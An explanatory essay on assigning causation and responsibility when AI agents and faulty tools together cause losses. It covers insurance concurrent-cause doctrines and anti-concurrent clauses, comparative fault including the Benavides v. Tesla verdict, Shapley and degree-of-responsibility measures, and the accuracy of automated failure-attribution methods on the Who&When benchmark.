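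Justice Clark, dissenting, thought that the exclusion plainly applied and that State Farm had no doubt set its price accordingly. He wrote that nothing in the contract suspended the exclusion when an accident had a second cause. The majority replied that nothing in it removed cover for a covered risk when an excluded risk also contributed. Both arguments relied on what the policy left out, so insurers could settle the question by adding a sentence about accidents with more than one cause.

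The court also stressed that the two causes were independent, since neither filing the trigger nor the careless driving caused the other. The double refund is harder to classify. The timeout prompted the resend, so those two events were not independent. But the timeout was independent of the agent's tendency to resend without checking, because neither caused the other. Whether *Partridge* fits therefore depends on whether the investigator identifies the cause as the agent's decision or the tendency behind it.

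*Partridge* concerned liability to another person. In *Garvey*, the California Supreme Court said some courts had "misinterpreted and misapplied" it by using it for damage to a policyholder's own property, where efficient proximate cause is the test. The rule still applies to liability. Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule* describes a later pollution case in which insurers wanted judgment without a trial because the state could not prove which part of the damage came from covered spills, and the court applied *Partridge* and refused. In California, *Partridge* would not help the shop recover its own $500, but it might help if a customer sued the shop over something the agent did.

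Florida has applied the concurrent-cause rule to property insurance. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Florida Supreme Court clarifies causation analysis for first party claims* (2016) describes the case of John Sebo, who bought a house in April 2005. The roof was leaking by May, Hurricane Wilma made the damage worse in October, and the house eventually had to be demolished. His policy excluded defective construction but covered rain and wind. An appeal court called for a new trial under efficient proximate cause, warning that the concurrent-cause rule would nullify every exclusion. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed and applied the rule, because rain and bad construction had acted together and nobody could say which was the efficient cause.

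This makes Florida's rule a fallback. Norton Rose Fulbright reads the decision to mean that the rule applies only if no efficient cause can be found, covered and excluded causes together produced the loss, and the policy has no applicable anti-concurrent clause. The firm adds that the decision leaves open what happens when the excluded cause sets off the covered one. That question would arise if the agent itself caused the timeout. Texas is stricter with policyholders, who recover only for the damage that the covered cause did alone and have to prove how much that was.

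### When one excluded cause is enough

Insurers responded to rulings like these by writing their own causation rule into policies. A homeowner's policy sold by the insurer Nationwide, which the Fifth Circuit's *Leonard v. Nationwide Mut. Ins* (2007) sets out, introduces its list of exclusions with typical wording. Three phrases do most of the work:

- "directly or indirectly" means that the excluded cause can be several steps away from the damage.
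- "even if another peril or event contributed" means that a covered cause doesn't rescue the claim.
- "concurrently or in any sequence" makes the order of events irrelevant, so the policyholder gains nothing by showing that a covered cause came first.

Paul and Julie Leonard lived less than 200 yards from the sea in Mississippi. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina damaged their roof and garage, and a storm surge flooded the ground floor with five feet of water. Their policy covered wind but excluded flooding, "whether or not driven by wind". The Leonards estimated the total damage at more than $130,000 and attributed about $47,000 of it to wind. The trial judge awarded them $1,228 for damage that wind alone had caused, and held the policy's anti-concurrent clause ambiguous and unenforceable.

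The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the award stand but upheld the clause. It held that the policy covered damage caused by wind alone, but not damage caused by water alone or by wind and water together. If wind tore off a roof and rain came in, the insurer would pay for the rain damage. If the storm surge then flooded the same rooms, the insurer could refuse to pay for the resulting loss.

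The federal judges were predicting how Mississippi's courts would rule, and they were partly wrong. In *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association* (2009), another Katrina case, the Mississippi Supreme Court held that the clause doesn't apply where wind and water caused separate losses, according to the legal blog InsureReinsure. Under the opinion, as quoted in Insurance Journal (2009), the right to payment "vests at time of loss", so a later flood can't cancel a claim for damage the wind had already done.

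This limit would matter in the overdraft example, where a bug in the payment service sent an extra $500 and the agent's resend sent another $500. If the shop's policy had an anti-concurrent clause, the insurer would still owe the $500 that the bug sent, because the agent had no part in that payment. It could refuse the $500 from the resend and the bank's overdraft fee, a single loss to which both the bug and the agent contributed. An investigator should therefore divide the loss as far as the evidence allows before anyone applies the clause.

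Where the loss can't be divided, the clause can make a dispute about causes irrelevant. In the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Arthur Bibeau v. Concord General Mutual Insurance Company* (2021), a house in Portland had cracked and sunk. The owner's expert put the losses at over $500,000 and blamed an old water leak, which he thought had pushed sand under the foundation. The insurer's expert blamed the loose fill under the house. The court did not have to choose between them, because the policy excluded earth movement of any origin and both sides agreed that the earth had moved. The court added that the anti-concurrent clause would override the efficient proximate cause doctrine even if Maine adopted it. The facts closely resemble those of *Sabella*, in which a pipe leaked into loose fill and the family recovered.

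The clause's effect depends on how the policy defines the excluded cause. The Maine court discusses a 2011 Nevada case in which the policy had nearly the same anti-concurrent wording, but its definition of earth movement did not say whether human causes counted. The Nevada court found the definition ambiguous and refused to apply the exclusion to soil that a burst pipe had moved.

AI exclusions could have the same weakness. Suppose a policy excludes "errors by an AI agent". In the SSCBench tests, some airline agents relied on a false success message that the tool's documentation treated as reliable. These agents arguably made no error, so no excluded cause would trigger the anti-concurrent clause. If the policy instead excludes "any loss involving AI", the quality of the agent's decision doesn't matter.

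### States that limit the clauses

Most American states that have considered anti-concurrent clauses enforce them, reasoning that insurers and policyholders may agree on their own rule about causes. The Fifth Circuit adds that insurers calculate premiums on the assumption that their exclusions will hold. It cites a concern from *Garvey* that an insurer forced to pay for risks it had not meant to cover could become insolvent after a major catastrophe.

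California doesn't allow insurers to override efficient proximate cause in this way, because the doctrine is part of its Insurance Code. Section 530 makes an insurer liable when a covered peril was the proximate cause, even if another peril was a remote cause. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, courts have repeatedly held that insurers cannot "contract around" this section. North Dakota also has a statute containing the doctrine, and courts in Washington and West Virginia have refused to let policy wording displace it. The Washington Supreme Court held in 1989 that if a covered risk starts a chain of events, an exclusion for the last step does not defeat the claim.

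A good argument for these limits is that covered perils often cause damage through other events, as when heavy rain saturates a hill and the hill slides into a factory. A policy that covers rain but excludes any loss to which earth movement contributed takes away much of the coverage the owner probably thought they had bought. The same would be true for a shop whose AI agent handles every payment, if its policy covered payment software failures but excluded any loss to which the agent's actions contributed. Most such failures would lose the shop money through something the agent did.

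Still, a limit on the clause doesn't guarantee payment. The efficient proximate cause rule then applies, so a California shop would have to show that the lost confirmation was the predominant cause of the double refund.

### The English default

In England, an exclusion can defeat a claim with mixed causes even without an anti-concurrent clause. In *Wayne Tank & Pump Co. Ltd. v. Employers' Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (1973), a company had installed a storage tank with a heated plastic pipe at a plasticine mill. The pipe could not withstand the heat. One of the company's employees switched on the current and left the equipment unattended, and the mill burned down. The company's liability policy excluded damage caused by the nature of the goods it supplied. The Court of Appeal held that the insurer did not have to pay, although leaving the equipment unattended was not an excluded cause.

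In the *Exeter* case about the wartime bomb, the Court of Appeal restated the rule that came out of this decision. If a covered cause and an excluded cause are about equally effective, the exclusion usually prevails. If the policy doesn't mention the other cause, the loss can still be covered. An insurer had to pay, for example, when a yacht was lost through both rough seas, which its policy covered, and defective design, which the policy neither covered nor excluded. An English shop could therefore recover for the double refund if its policy covers software failures and doesn't mention AI, but it would probably recover nothing if the same policy had an AI exclusion.

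*Concurrent proximate causes and insurance claims*, by Fenchurch Law, a firm that acts for policyholders, uses an example with two policies to argue that *Wayne Tank* is wrong. Suppose the shop buys one policy that covers payment software but excludes AI decisions, and another that covers AI decisions but excludes failures of outside software. It has paid to insure both causes of the double refund, yet under *Wayne Tank* neither insurer pays, while under *Partridge* both would be liable. The objection is persuasive about what the shop could fairly expect, but less so as a reading of either contract, since each insurer promised only what its own policy says. A buyer can avoid the gap by insuring both causes under one policy.

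For a shop with a single policy that covers software failures and excludes AI decisions, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Deciding question | Does the shop recover its $500? |
|---|---|---|
| *Partridge*, if extended to a policyholder's own losses | Was a covered cause one of the proximate causes? | Yes |
| *Sebo* | Is there an efficient cause? If not, did a covered cause contribute? | Yes, unless the resend was the efficient cause |
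| Texas | What did the covered cause do alone? | No |
| *Wayne Tank* | Was the excluded cause about as effective as the covered one? | No, if it was |
| Anti-concurrent clause | Did the excluded cause contribute? | No, where courts enforce the clause |

An insurer has to show less under an anti-concurrent clause than under *Wayne Tank*. A minor slip by the agent might be enough to exclude coverage under the clause, but not under *Wayne Tank*, because it would not be about as effective a cause of the harm as a serious software failure.

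### AI exclusions and AI cover

Insurers have recently begun to add AI exclusions to ordinary policies and to sell separate AI cover. Leung and colleagues quote one exclusion for general liability policies, published by the insurance data company Verisk, which removes losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The motor vehicle exclusion in Partridge's homeowner's policy also used the words "arising out of", but State Farm still had to cover the claim. The court read the words broadly in the policy that granted cover and was willing to read them narrowly in the one that excluded it. In California, an insurer that relied on those words alone might still have to pay a liability claim with an independent covered cause. Courts elsewhere may read them more favourably to insurers.

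In their survey, Leung and colleagues count a threat as excluded whenever the exclusion's "arising out of AI" wording would apply to it, whether or not the underlying policy would otherwise have paid. This is a sensible way to map what insurers intend, but it may overstate how often an exclusion would defeat a claim with mixed causes.

Many policies still have no wording about AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, particularly for cyber, professional and general liability. Leung and colleagues point out that the parties to a dispute under one of these policies may disagree about whether AI caused the loss, was the tool or product involved, or was merely in the background.

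Separate AI cover often names a broad class of event, such as "AI Model Error" or "AI Agent Failure". A buyer can't tell from such a label whether the insurer would pay if a broken payment tool also contributed. The survey by Leung and colleagues can't answer this because it is based on public materials. A buyer should ask for the exclusions that apply to outside software and check them for phrases like "in any sequence".

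Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream AI model providers, because one defective model could produce claims from many customers at once. Such an exclusion could cause a dispute in almost any agent claim. The shop's agent runs on a provider's model, so an insurer could describe the careless resend as either a covered error by the agent or an excluded failure of the model. Limiting the exclusion to defects that affect many customers at once would better fit its purpose. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, which would at least give both sides a common account of the facts.

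### The same rules in scoring agents

An evaluator deciding whether a failed run should count against the model faces the same choice as an insurer. One option is to discard every failed run in which the environment faulted. This works like an anti-concurrent clause, because a single tool fault excuses the model however bad its decisions were. If the evaluator instead counts every failed run in which the model made a contributing error, regardless of what else went wrong, the policy works like a concurrent-cause rule.

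Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, came close to the second approach. To build a program that finds the steps responsible for an agent's failure, they needed failed runs in which people had marked those steps. They had the model Qwen3.5-27B attempt 203 tasks with real tools, and 100 runs failed. They removed 12 that either failed solely because one search service kept timing out or had empty logs. They kept runs in which that service's timeouts were only part of the cause. If a tool returned an error and the agent handled it badly, they marked the agent's step as contributing to the failure.

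They didn't fault an agent for trying different search terms without success, but if it repeated the same query after the same failure, they counted an error from the second attempt onwards. Their definition doesn't require that correcting a marked step would have saved the task, because failures often combine several errors and the people marking them could not rerun the agent. So some runs marked with an agent error may have failed because of a tool, whatever the agent did. Empty logs also differ from timeouts, because a missing record doesn't show that the agent was blameless.

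Yeh and colleagues were selecting test data, not grading Qwen, but exclusions like theirs can change a grade. Qwen failed 49.3% of the 203 tasks. Removing the 12 runs entirely leaves 88 failures in 191 runs, a failure rate of 46.1%. Removing them from the failures but keeping them in the total gives 43.3%.

The differences can be much larger when many failures have mixed causes. In an invented log of 1,000 runs, 200 fail: 80 because of the model alone, 50 because of a tool alone, and 70 because of both. With all 1,000 runs as the denominator, the model's failure rate depends on the rule:

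| Failures charged to the model | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those it caused alone | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Those, plus half of each mixed failure | (80 + 35) / 1,000 | 11.5% |
| All those to which it contributed | (80 + 70) / 1,000 | 15% |
| Every failure | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

The 20% is the failure rate a customer would experience, and the 15% is how often the model's errors contributed to a failure. Assigning half shares needs a separate justification. The 8% understates how often the model fails when its tools work, because it leaves out the failures in runs with tool faults but still counts the model's successes in those runs.

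Suppose the tool faulted in 300 runs, which include the 120 failures it contributed to and 180 runs that succeeded anyway. In the other 700 runs the tools worked, and the model alone caused 80 failures, a rate of 11.4%. In the 300 runs with a tool fault, the model contributed to 70 failures, or 23.3%. Reporting both rates is better than combining them, because they show separately how often the model contributes to failure when its tools work and when they break.

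The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model attempts the same tasks with the same tool faults, and it causes 100 failures alone and contributes to 20 mixed ones. It ranks worse than the first model if only the failures it caused alone count (10% against 8%), but better if every failure it contributed to counts (12% against 15%). The second model makes more mistakes when nothing is broken but handles broken tools better, so a shop with an unreliable payment service might well prefer it.

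### Who repairs, and who looks for small faults

If both the tool fault and the model's error were necessary in each of the 70 mixed failures, repairing the tool would prevent 120 failures and correcting the model's decisions would prevent 150. The scoring rule affects who has a reason to act, but not how many failures each fix would prevent.

If a tool fault excuses the model, its developer can't improve the score by training it to handle faults better, because the 70 mixed failures don't count. The developer can also lower the failure rate without improving the model, by finding more faults. For example, it might point to a brief tool delay in 20 of the 80 failures that the model caused alone. If the evaluator discards those runs without checking whether the delay mattered, the rate falls from 8% to 6%.

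If every failure the model contributed to is counted against it, its developer has a reason to work on all 150. If only the failures the tool caused alone are counted against the tool, its owner is held responsible for just 50 of the 120 that a repair would prevent. Counting all 200 failures against the model might lead its developer to press for better tools, but it also penalises the developer for 50 failures that no better decision would have avoided. When the goal is repair, it makes more sense to count against each side every failure it contributed to, 150 for the model and 120 for the tool. The total exceeds 200 because these are counts of preventable failures, not shares of blame.

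Insurance creates similar incentives. An anti-concurrent clause makes the shop pay for mixed losses, so the shop has a strong reason to require a status check before any resend. If the insurer pays instead, under a concurrent-cause rule, it has a reason to demand that check or charge more. Neither rule gives the payment company much reason to fix its lost confirmations unless the shop or the insurer can recover the money from it.

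Each rule also gives one side a reason to look for a small contributing cause. The shop will look for a tool fault under a concurrent-cause rule, and the insurer will look for a careless step under an anti-concurrent clause. An agent's run with hundreds of tool calls will often contain both a slow or garbled reply and a questionable choice, so it matters how small a cause can be and still count. Barnes & Thornburg describe the concurrent-cause doctrine as protecting the policyholder if a covered cause was necessary for the loss, "no matter how insignificant" it was. A treatise that the Fifth Circuit quotes is stricter and requires causes that "appreciably contribute".

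An investigator can limit this by requiring the same proof for a tool fault as for an agent's decision. Either should count as a cause only if replays show that removing it makes the harm less likely or, where either alone would have been enough, if it passes the NESS test on the recorded facts. An evaluator should also define tool faults before seeing which runs failed, and look for them as carefully in successful runs as in failed ones. A brief delay that is just as common in successful runs is a poor explanation for the failures.

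## Dividing the harm into percentages

Under an anti-concurrent clause, a shop recovers nothing for a loss that its agent's careless step helped cause, however badly the payment tool failed. The common law once treated injured people similarly. Goudkamp and Klar recount in *Apportionment of Damages for Contributory Negligence* that any fault by the claimant that helped cause the damage defeated the whole claim, even if the defendant's fault was far worse. In the first half of the twentieth century, as cars brought more road accidents, most legislatures replaced this rule with what American lawyers call comparative fault. The court assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility and reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's own percentage.

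Some harm needs no percentages because it divides into parts with separate causes, like the two extra $500 payments in the overdraft example. The bank's fee and the $500 lost in the original double refund don't divide this way.

According to the blog Schachtman Law, claimants once had to prove how much of the harm each defendant had caused. Twentieth-century courts moved that burden to the defendants, who became liable for all of the harm unless they could prove their own shares.

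### How courts weigh conduct

When the harm is a single whole, courts compare the parties' responsibility for it. Under British law, judges reduce damages by what is "just and equitable" given the claimant's share in the responsibility, and they express the shares as percentages that add up to 100. Common-law courts consider blameworthiness, meaning how far each party fell short of reasonable care. British, Australian and American courts may also weigh "causal potency", roughly how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the harm.

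Goudkamp and Klar trace the idea of causal potency to *Davies v. Swan Motor Co.* (1949). A man riding on the steps of a dustcart died when a bus hit it, and the Court of Appeal cut the damages by 20%. Lord Justice Denning wrote that standing on the steps was an equally potent cause whether a negligent employee or a playing boy did it, although one might be much more to blame than the other. He didn't explain how to tell which of two causes is more potent, and Goudkamp and Klar argue that nobody has done so since.

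They also reject his reason for using the criterion. Causation decides whether a claimant's carelessness counts at all, but that doesn't mean it should also decide how much the carelessness counts. Similarly, a replay can show that the agent's resend was necessary for the loss and so qualifies for a share, but it can't determine how large that share should be.

Canadian courts compare only the parties' blame. UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability* describes the test as the parties' "degree of departure from the standard of care". On that test, the careless resend would probably get more than half of the responsibility for the double refund, because one call would have shown that the money had already been sent. But if the payment company had known for months that its tool reported completed payments as timeouts, the company might well get the larger share, even though every replay would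 have the same result.

An agent's share has to go to a person or a company. Yao cites a California law, AB 316, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy alone as a defence. Yao also observes that debates about AI liability have made little use of comparative fault because they lack a principled method for breaking down a long interaction between a person and an agent. In the refund example, a court would have to divide responsibility for the resend between the developer and the shop.

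### When one party can't pay

Suppose a court assigns 60% of the responsibility for the shop's $500 loss to the agent's developer and 40% to the payment company, which has gone bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the shop gets $300. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the full $500 from the developer. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes the traditional rule in Pennsylvania, under which the injured party may pursue one wrongdoer for the entire judgment but can't claim again from the others once someone has paid it. The developer can then seek $200 from the payment company, which lawyers call contribution, but may never receive it.

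Joint and several liability moves the risk of an unpaid share from the injured party to the wrongdoer who can pay. This is easiest to defend when the tool fault and the agent's poor decision were both necessary for the harm, because a careful decision by the agent would then have prevented the entire loss. It is harder to defend when the developer's share is 5% and the developer has to pay for everything.

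### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and the maker of his car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

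In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) put the total compensatory damages at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the website CarComplaints, lists what Tesla has to pay, and the amounts match a share of exactly 33%:

| | Before the division | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
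| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | Tesla only | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

The jury could assign McGee a share of the fault even though he had already settled and was not a defendant. The comparative fault section in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) allows a defendant to ask for this if it can prove the absent person's fault. The same section makes each party in such a case liable only for its own percentage, so Tesla doesn't owe McGee's 67%, which comes to $86.43 million. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have sought that sum from Tesla too, less any credit for the settlement.

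The 33% doesn't measure how much of the crash the car caused. Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause, since he kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. His admission shows that his inattention was necessary for the crash, but a different design might also have prevented it. The plaintiffs' experts said Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked, monitored the driver with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla replies that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. If the jury was right that the design contributed, a better design would probably have prevented the whole crash, not a third of it, so an engineer who took 33% as the value of a repair would badly underestimate it.

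Outsiders can only guess how the jurors chose their figures. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the punitive damages were a response to Tesla's cover-up of crash data. Tesla called the accusation false and said the evidence about the data prejudiced the jury on every issue. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations over that data, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. But conduct after a crash can't have contributed to the crash, so it should not affect the 33%.

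The percentage may also limit the punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensatory damages. The trial judge applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the limit is three times Tesla's part of the compensatory damages, or $127.71 million. The Chamber objects that under the judge's method, a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

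In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, so the percentages may be overturned.

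This case also differs from an agent incident in that a person made the poor decision and the automated system was the tool. Jurors may judge a careless person differently from a careless model, so McGee's 67% is no guide to the share to assign to an AI agent's decision.

### A split calculated from replays

An investigator can calculate percentages from the four-cell table of refund replays without judging anyone's conduct. A double refund occurred in 1% of runs with neither factor, 4% with only the confirmation lost, 2% with only the poor decision rule, and 81% with both. Together, the two factors added 80 percentage points.

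In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total, originally for players who gain something by cooperating in a game. The investigator adds the factors one at a time, notes how much each one raises the rate, and averages the results over every possible order. With two factors, there are two orders:

| Order | Lost confirmation adds | Poor decision rule adds |
|---|---|---|
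| Fault first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 81 − 4 = 77 |
| Decision first | 81 − 2 = 79 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Average | 41 | 39 |

The fault gets 41 of the 80 points (51%) and the decision gets 39 (49%). This looks like a finding that the fault mattered slightly more, but most of it comes from the method. The fault adds 3 points alone, and the decision adds 1. The rest appears only when both are present:

81 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 76

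With two factors, the Shapley method always splits this joint part in half, so each factor gets 38 points on top of what it adds alone. The even split follows from symmetry, one of the conditions on which Shapley based the formula, which requires that factors that make the same difference get the same share. That is a reasonable convention for dividing a payment, but it doesn't measure who behaved worse. The split would be the same if the developer had known about the careless retries for a year and released the model anyway, or if the payment company had ignored hundreds of complaints, because neither fact would change the four rates.

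The shares also depend on how many factors the investigator lists. Suppose the harm occurs only when a third factor is also present, the service's inability to recognise a repeated request. Each factor then gets a third. The agent's share falls from about a half to a third only because the investigator listed another factor, and the payment company, which is responsible for the other two, now has two thirds.

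### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004, which they called the degree of responsibility. It is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. In the double refund, the outcome already depends on each factor, so k is 0 and both factors score 1. In the overdraft example, where either extra payment was enough, the resend makes a difference only once the bug's payment is gone. So k is 1, and each factor scores 1/2.

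The two scores of 1/2 for the overdraft add up to 1 only by coincidence, so they aren't shares of the harm. The scores for the double refund add up to 2. In the case of the 26 mills that polluted a creek, if 15 discharges were enough to do the damage, 11 other mills would have to stop before any one mill made a difference. Each mill therefore scores 1/12, and the scores add up to about 2.2. A court that awarded damages by these scores would make the mills pay more than twice the loss.

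The measure is more useful for sorting through a long trajectory. Correcting a step that scores 1 would have prevented the harm, while correcting a step that scores 1/12 would have helped only if many other things had also changed. But the measure counts changes and ignores their size. In the example where the service overpaid by $500 and the agent mistakenly credited the customer one cent, the cent scores 1/2 because it would have been decisive if the overpayment had been exactly $400.

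### Whether causation has degrees

Some lawyers think looking for causal percentages is a mistake. Goudkamp and Klar quote the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who called dividing damages by degree of causation "a hopeless enterprise" because the result need not match what an ordinary person would think just. Wright's NESS test supports this objection, because a factor either passes or fails the test and can't be 40% necessary.

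Percentages fit ultimate liability better than they fit causation, and Wright (2021) separates the two in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*. The American Law Institute (2000) likewise applies degrees to responsibility rather than causation, describing its volume on apportionment as covering wrongdoers who may be responsible "in varying degrees for a single injury". Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, is more hopeful about comparing causes. He examines what people can mean when they say that one cause was more important than another, and looks for a workable comparison by combining two of those meanings.

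Courts also use percentages to express uncertainty about causation. Wright and Puppe note that where causation is generally impossible to prove, some courts make defendants pay in proportion to the statistical probability that they caused the harm. A 40% chance that a tool fault caused a loss is different from a 40% share of a loss to which the fault certainly contributed.

The best reply to the objection is that shares can be useful without measuring causation. Somebody has to bear the $500, so the payments must add up to $500 whether or not causation has degrees. Shares also give each party a reason to take care, though not always a strong enough one. Suppose double refunds cost $10,000 a year, and either company could prevent them all, the payment company for $7,000 a year and the developer for $6,000. If each company bears half the losses, each saves only $5,000 by acting, so neither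 acts, even though either repair would cost less than the total losses. Unless the companies agree to share the cost of a repair, putting the whole loss on the developer would be better.

### Reporting the joint part

An investigator should report what the replays measured and keep any division of the joint part separate. For the double refund, the finding could read:

Together, the lost confirmation and the careless decision rule raised the rate of double refunds from 1% to 81%. On its own, the lost confirmation added 3 percentage points, and the decision rule on its own added 1. The other 76 points (95% interval: about 69 to 83) appeared only when both were present. Nothing in the replays supports assigning those points to either factor.

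On these figures, the fault's share could be anything from 3 to 79 of the 80 points, depending on how the joint part is divided. More replays would not narrow that range much, because the uncertainty is about this division, not the size of the joint part.

The Shapley split looks more precise than it is, even to someone who accepts an even division. The gap between 41 and 39 equals the gap between 4% and 2% in the replays, which has a 95% interval of about −1 to 5 points. Even if the true rates were those in the table, roughly 15% of repeat experiments would give the decision a share at least as large as the fault's.

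A gap this small could decide a claim. Under Florida's statute, a claimant who is more than 50% at fault for their own harm recovers nothing in most negligence cases. Suppose the shop were held responsible for its agent's decision, and a court mistook the Shapley split for a finding of fault. The shop would recover $255 of its $500 loss if its share were 49%, but nothing if its share were 51%.

The recommended format also has to work when the factors combine differently. The table below applies it to the double refund, to an invented case in which the two factors act independently, and to the replays of the overdraft:

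| Case | Neither | Fault only | Decision only | Both | Joint part | Fault's possible share | Shapley share of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | 1% | 4% | 2% | 81% | 76 | 3 to 79 of 80 | 41 |
| Independent factors | 1% | 21% | 11% | 31% | 0 | 20 of 30 | 20 |
| Overdraft | 1% | 98% | 85% | 99% | −83 | 14 to 97 of 98 | 55.5 |

When the factors are independent, there is no joint part to divide, so the investigator can report a split of 20 points to 10 without choosing a convention. In the overdraft case, the suggested wording, that most of the harm appeared only when both factors were present, would be false. Either factor alone does nearly all the harm that the two do together, which makes the joint part negative. The investigator should instead write that the bug alone added 97 points and the careless rule alone added 84, but that together they added only 98 because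 their effects overlap.

The format doesn't help people who need a single number, such as a court dividing damages or two companies whose contract calls for percentages. They should compare the parties' conduct, set the number on that basis, and give their reasons, for example "60% to the developer, because one call would have prevented the loss". A contract can also fix in advance how the joint part is divided, perhaps half each. That avoids an argument after the loss, but neither company pays a larger share for behaving worse.

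## How reliable automated attribution is

Finding the cause of an agent's failure by hand is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs for an early benchmark, described in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A company whose agents fail thousands of times a week can't label failures that slowly, let alone replay each one 200 times under four conditions. Researchers have therefore built systems that use a language model to read the trajectory and identify the step that caused the failure. On that benchmark, the best of these systems pick the same step as the experts about half the time. Most are also built to find one earliest decisive error in every failure, which fits joint failures poorly.

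### Who&When and the single decisive error

The benchmark, Who&When, covers multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles pass messages to one another. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some have 130 steps. Each label names one responsible agent, one step and a reason.

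Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error with a version of the but-for test. An agent's action is decisive if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several actions meet this test, the earliest counts as the cause. This rule, like the trigger test in insurance law, is a convention for choosing among necessary causes.

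The experts judged all this from the logs, and their written guideline differed from the definition. It told them to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and to choose one even if none had made an obvious mistake. They could not name a tool or a website as the cause, although they sometimes had to work out whether a site lacked the information or the agent had failed to find it. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

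Under these rules, the label for the double refund would be the resend, and it could not include the lost confirmation. The overdraft has no decisive error, because the agent's resend and a bug in the payment service were each enough to cause it, so the account is overdrawn even if the agent acts correctly. The guideline would still require the experts to name an agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, fill this gap in the definition by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That would be the resend, since correcting it shrinks the overdraft from $600 to $100. Fixing the bug would shrink it by as much, but the bug isn't a step in the trajectory.

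Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to find the labelled step: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was most accurate at naming the agent (53.5%), and reading one step at a time was most accurate at naming the step (14.2%). On the short runs, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing (about 13% against 19%).

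### Scores since 2025

Later methods do much better. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to trace how each step depends on earlier ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores each step from a model's internal activity and uses the model's attention patterns to trace a suspected error back to earlier steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes results from simply prompting newer models.

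| Method | Exact step, algorithm-generated runs | Exact step, hand-crafted system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| Rafi and colleagues, best model for each | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra, prompting only | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, prompting only | 46.0% | 39.3% |

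The ranking is less certain than it looks because the test sets appear to be small. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by only one run on the long set. Still, newer models with a plain prompt do about as well as FALAT did with older ones.

Accuracy still depends on the method when the model stays the same. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested their system, also called DeFA, and seven others on all 184 runs. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7% of runs, while the best of the three original methods found it in 31.5%. With two other models, DeFA reached 48.9% and 50.0%. Its accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell to 17.2% in runs of 33 to 130 steps. A serious incident can involve a much longer run than any in this benchmark. The Mythos 5 run in Anthropic's cyber test was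 more than ten times as long as the benchmark's longest.

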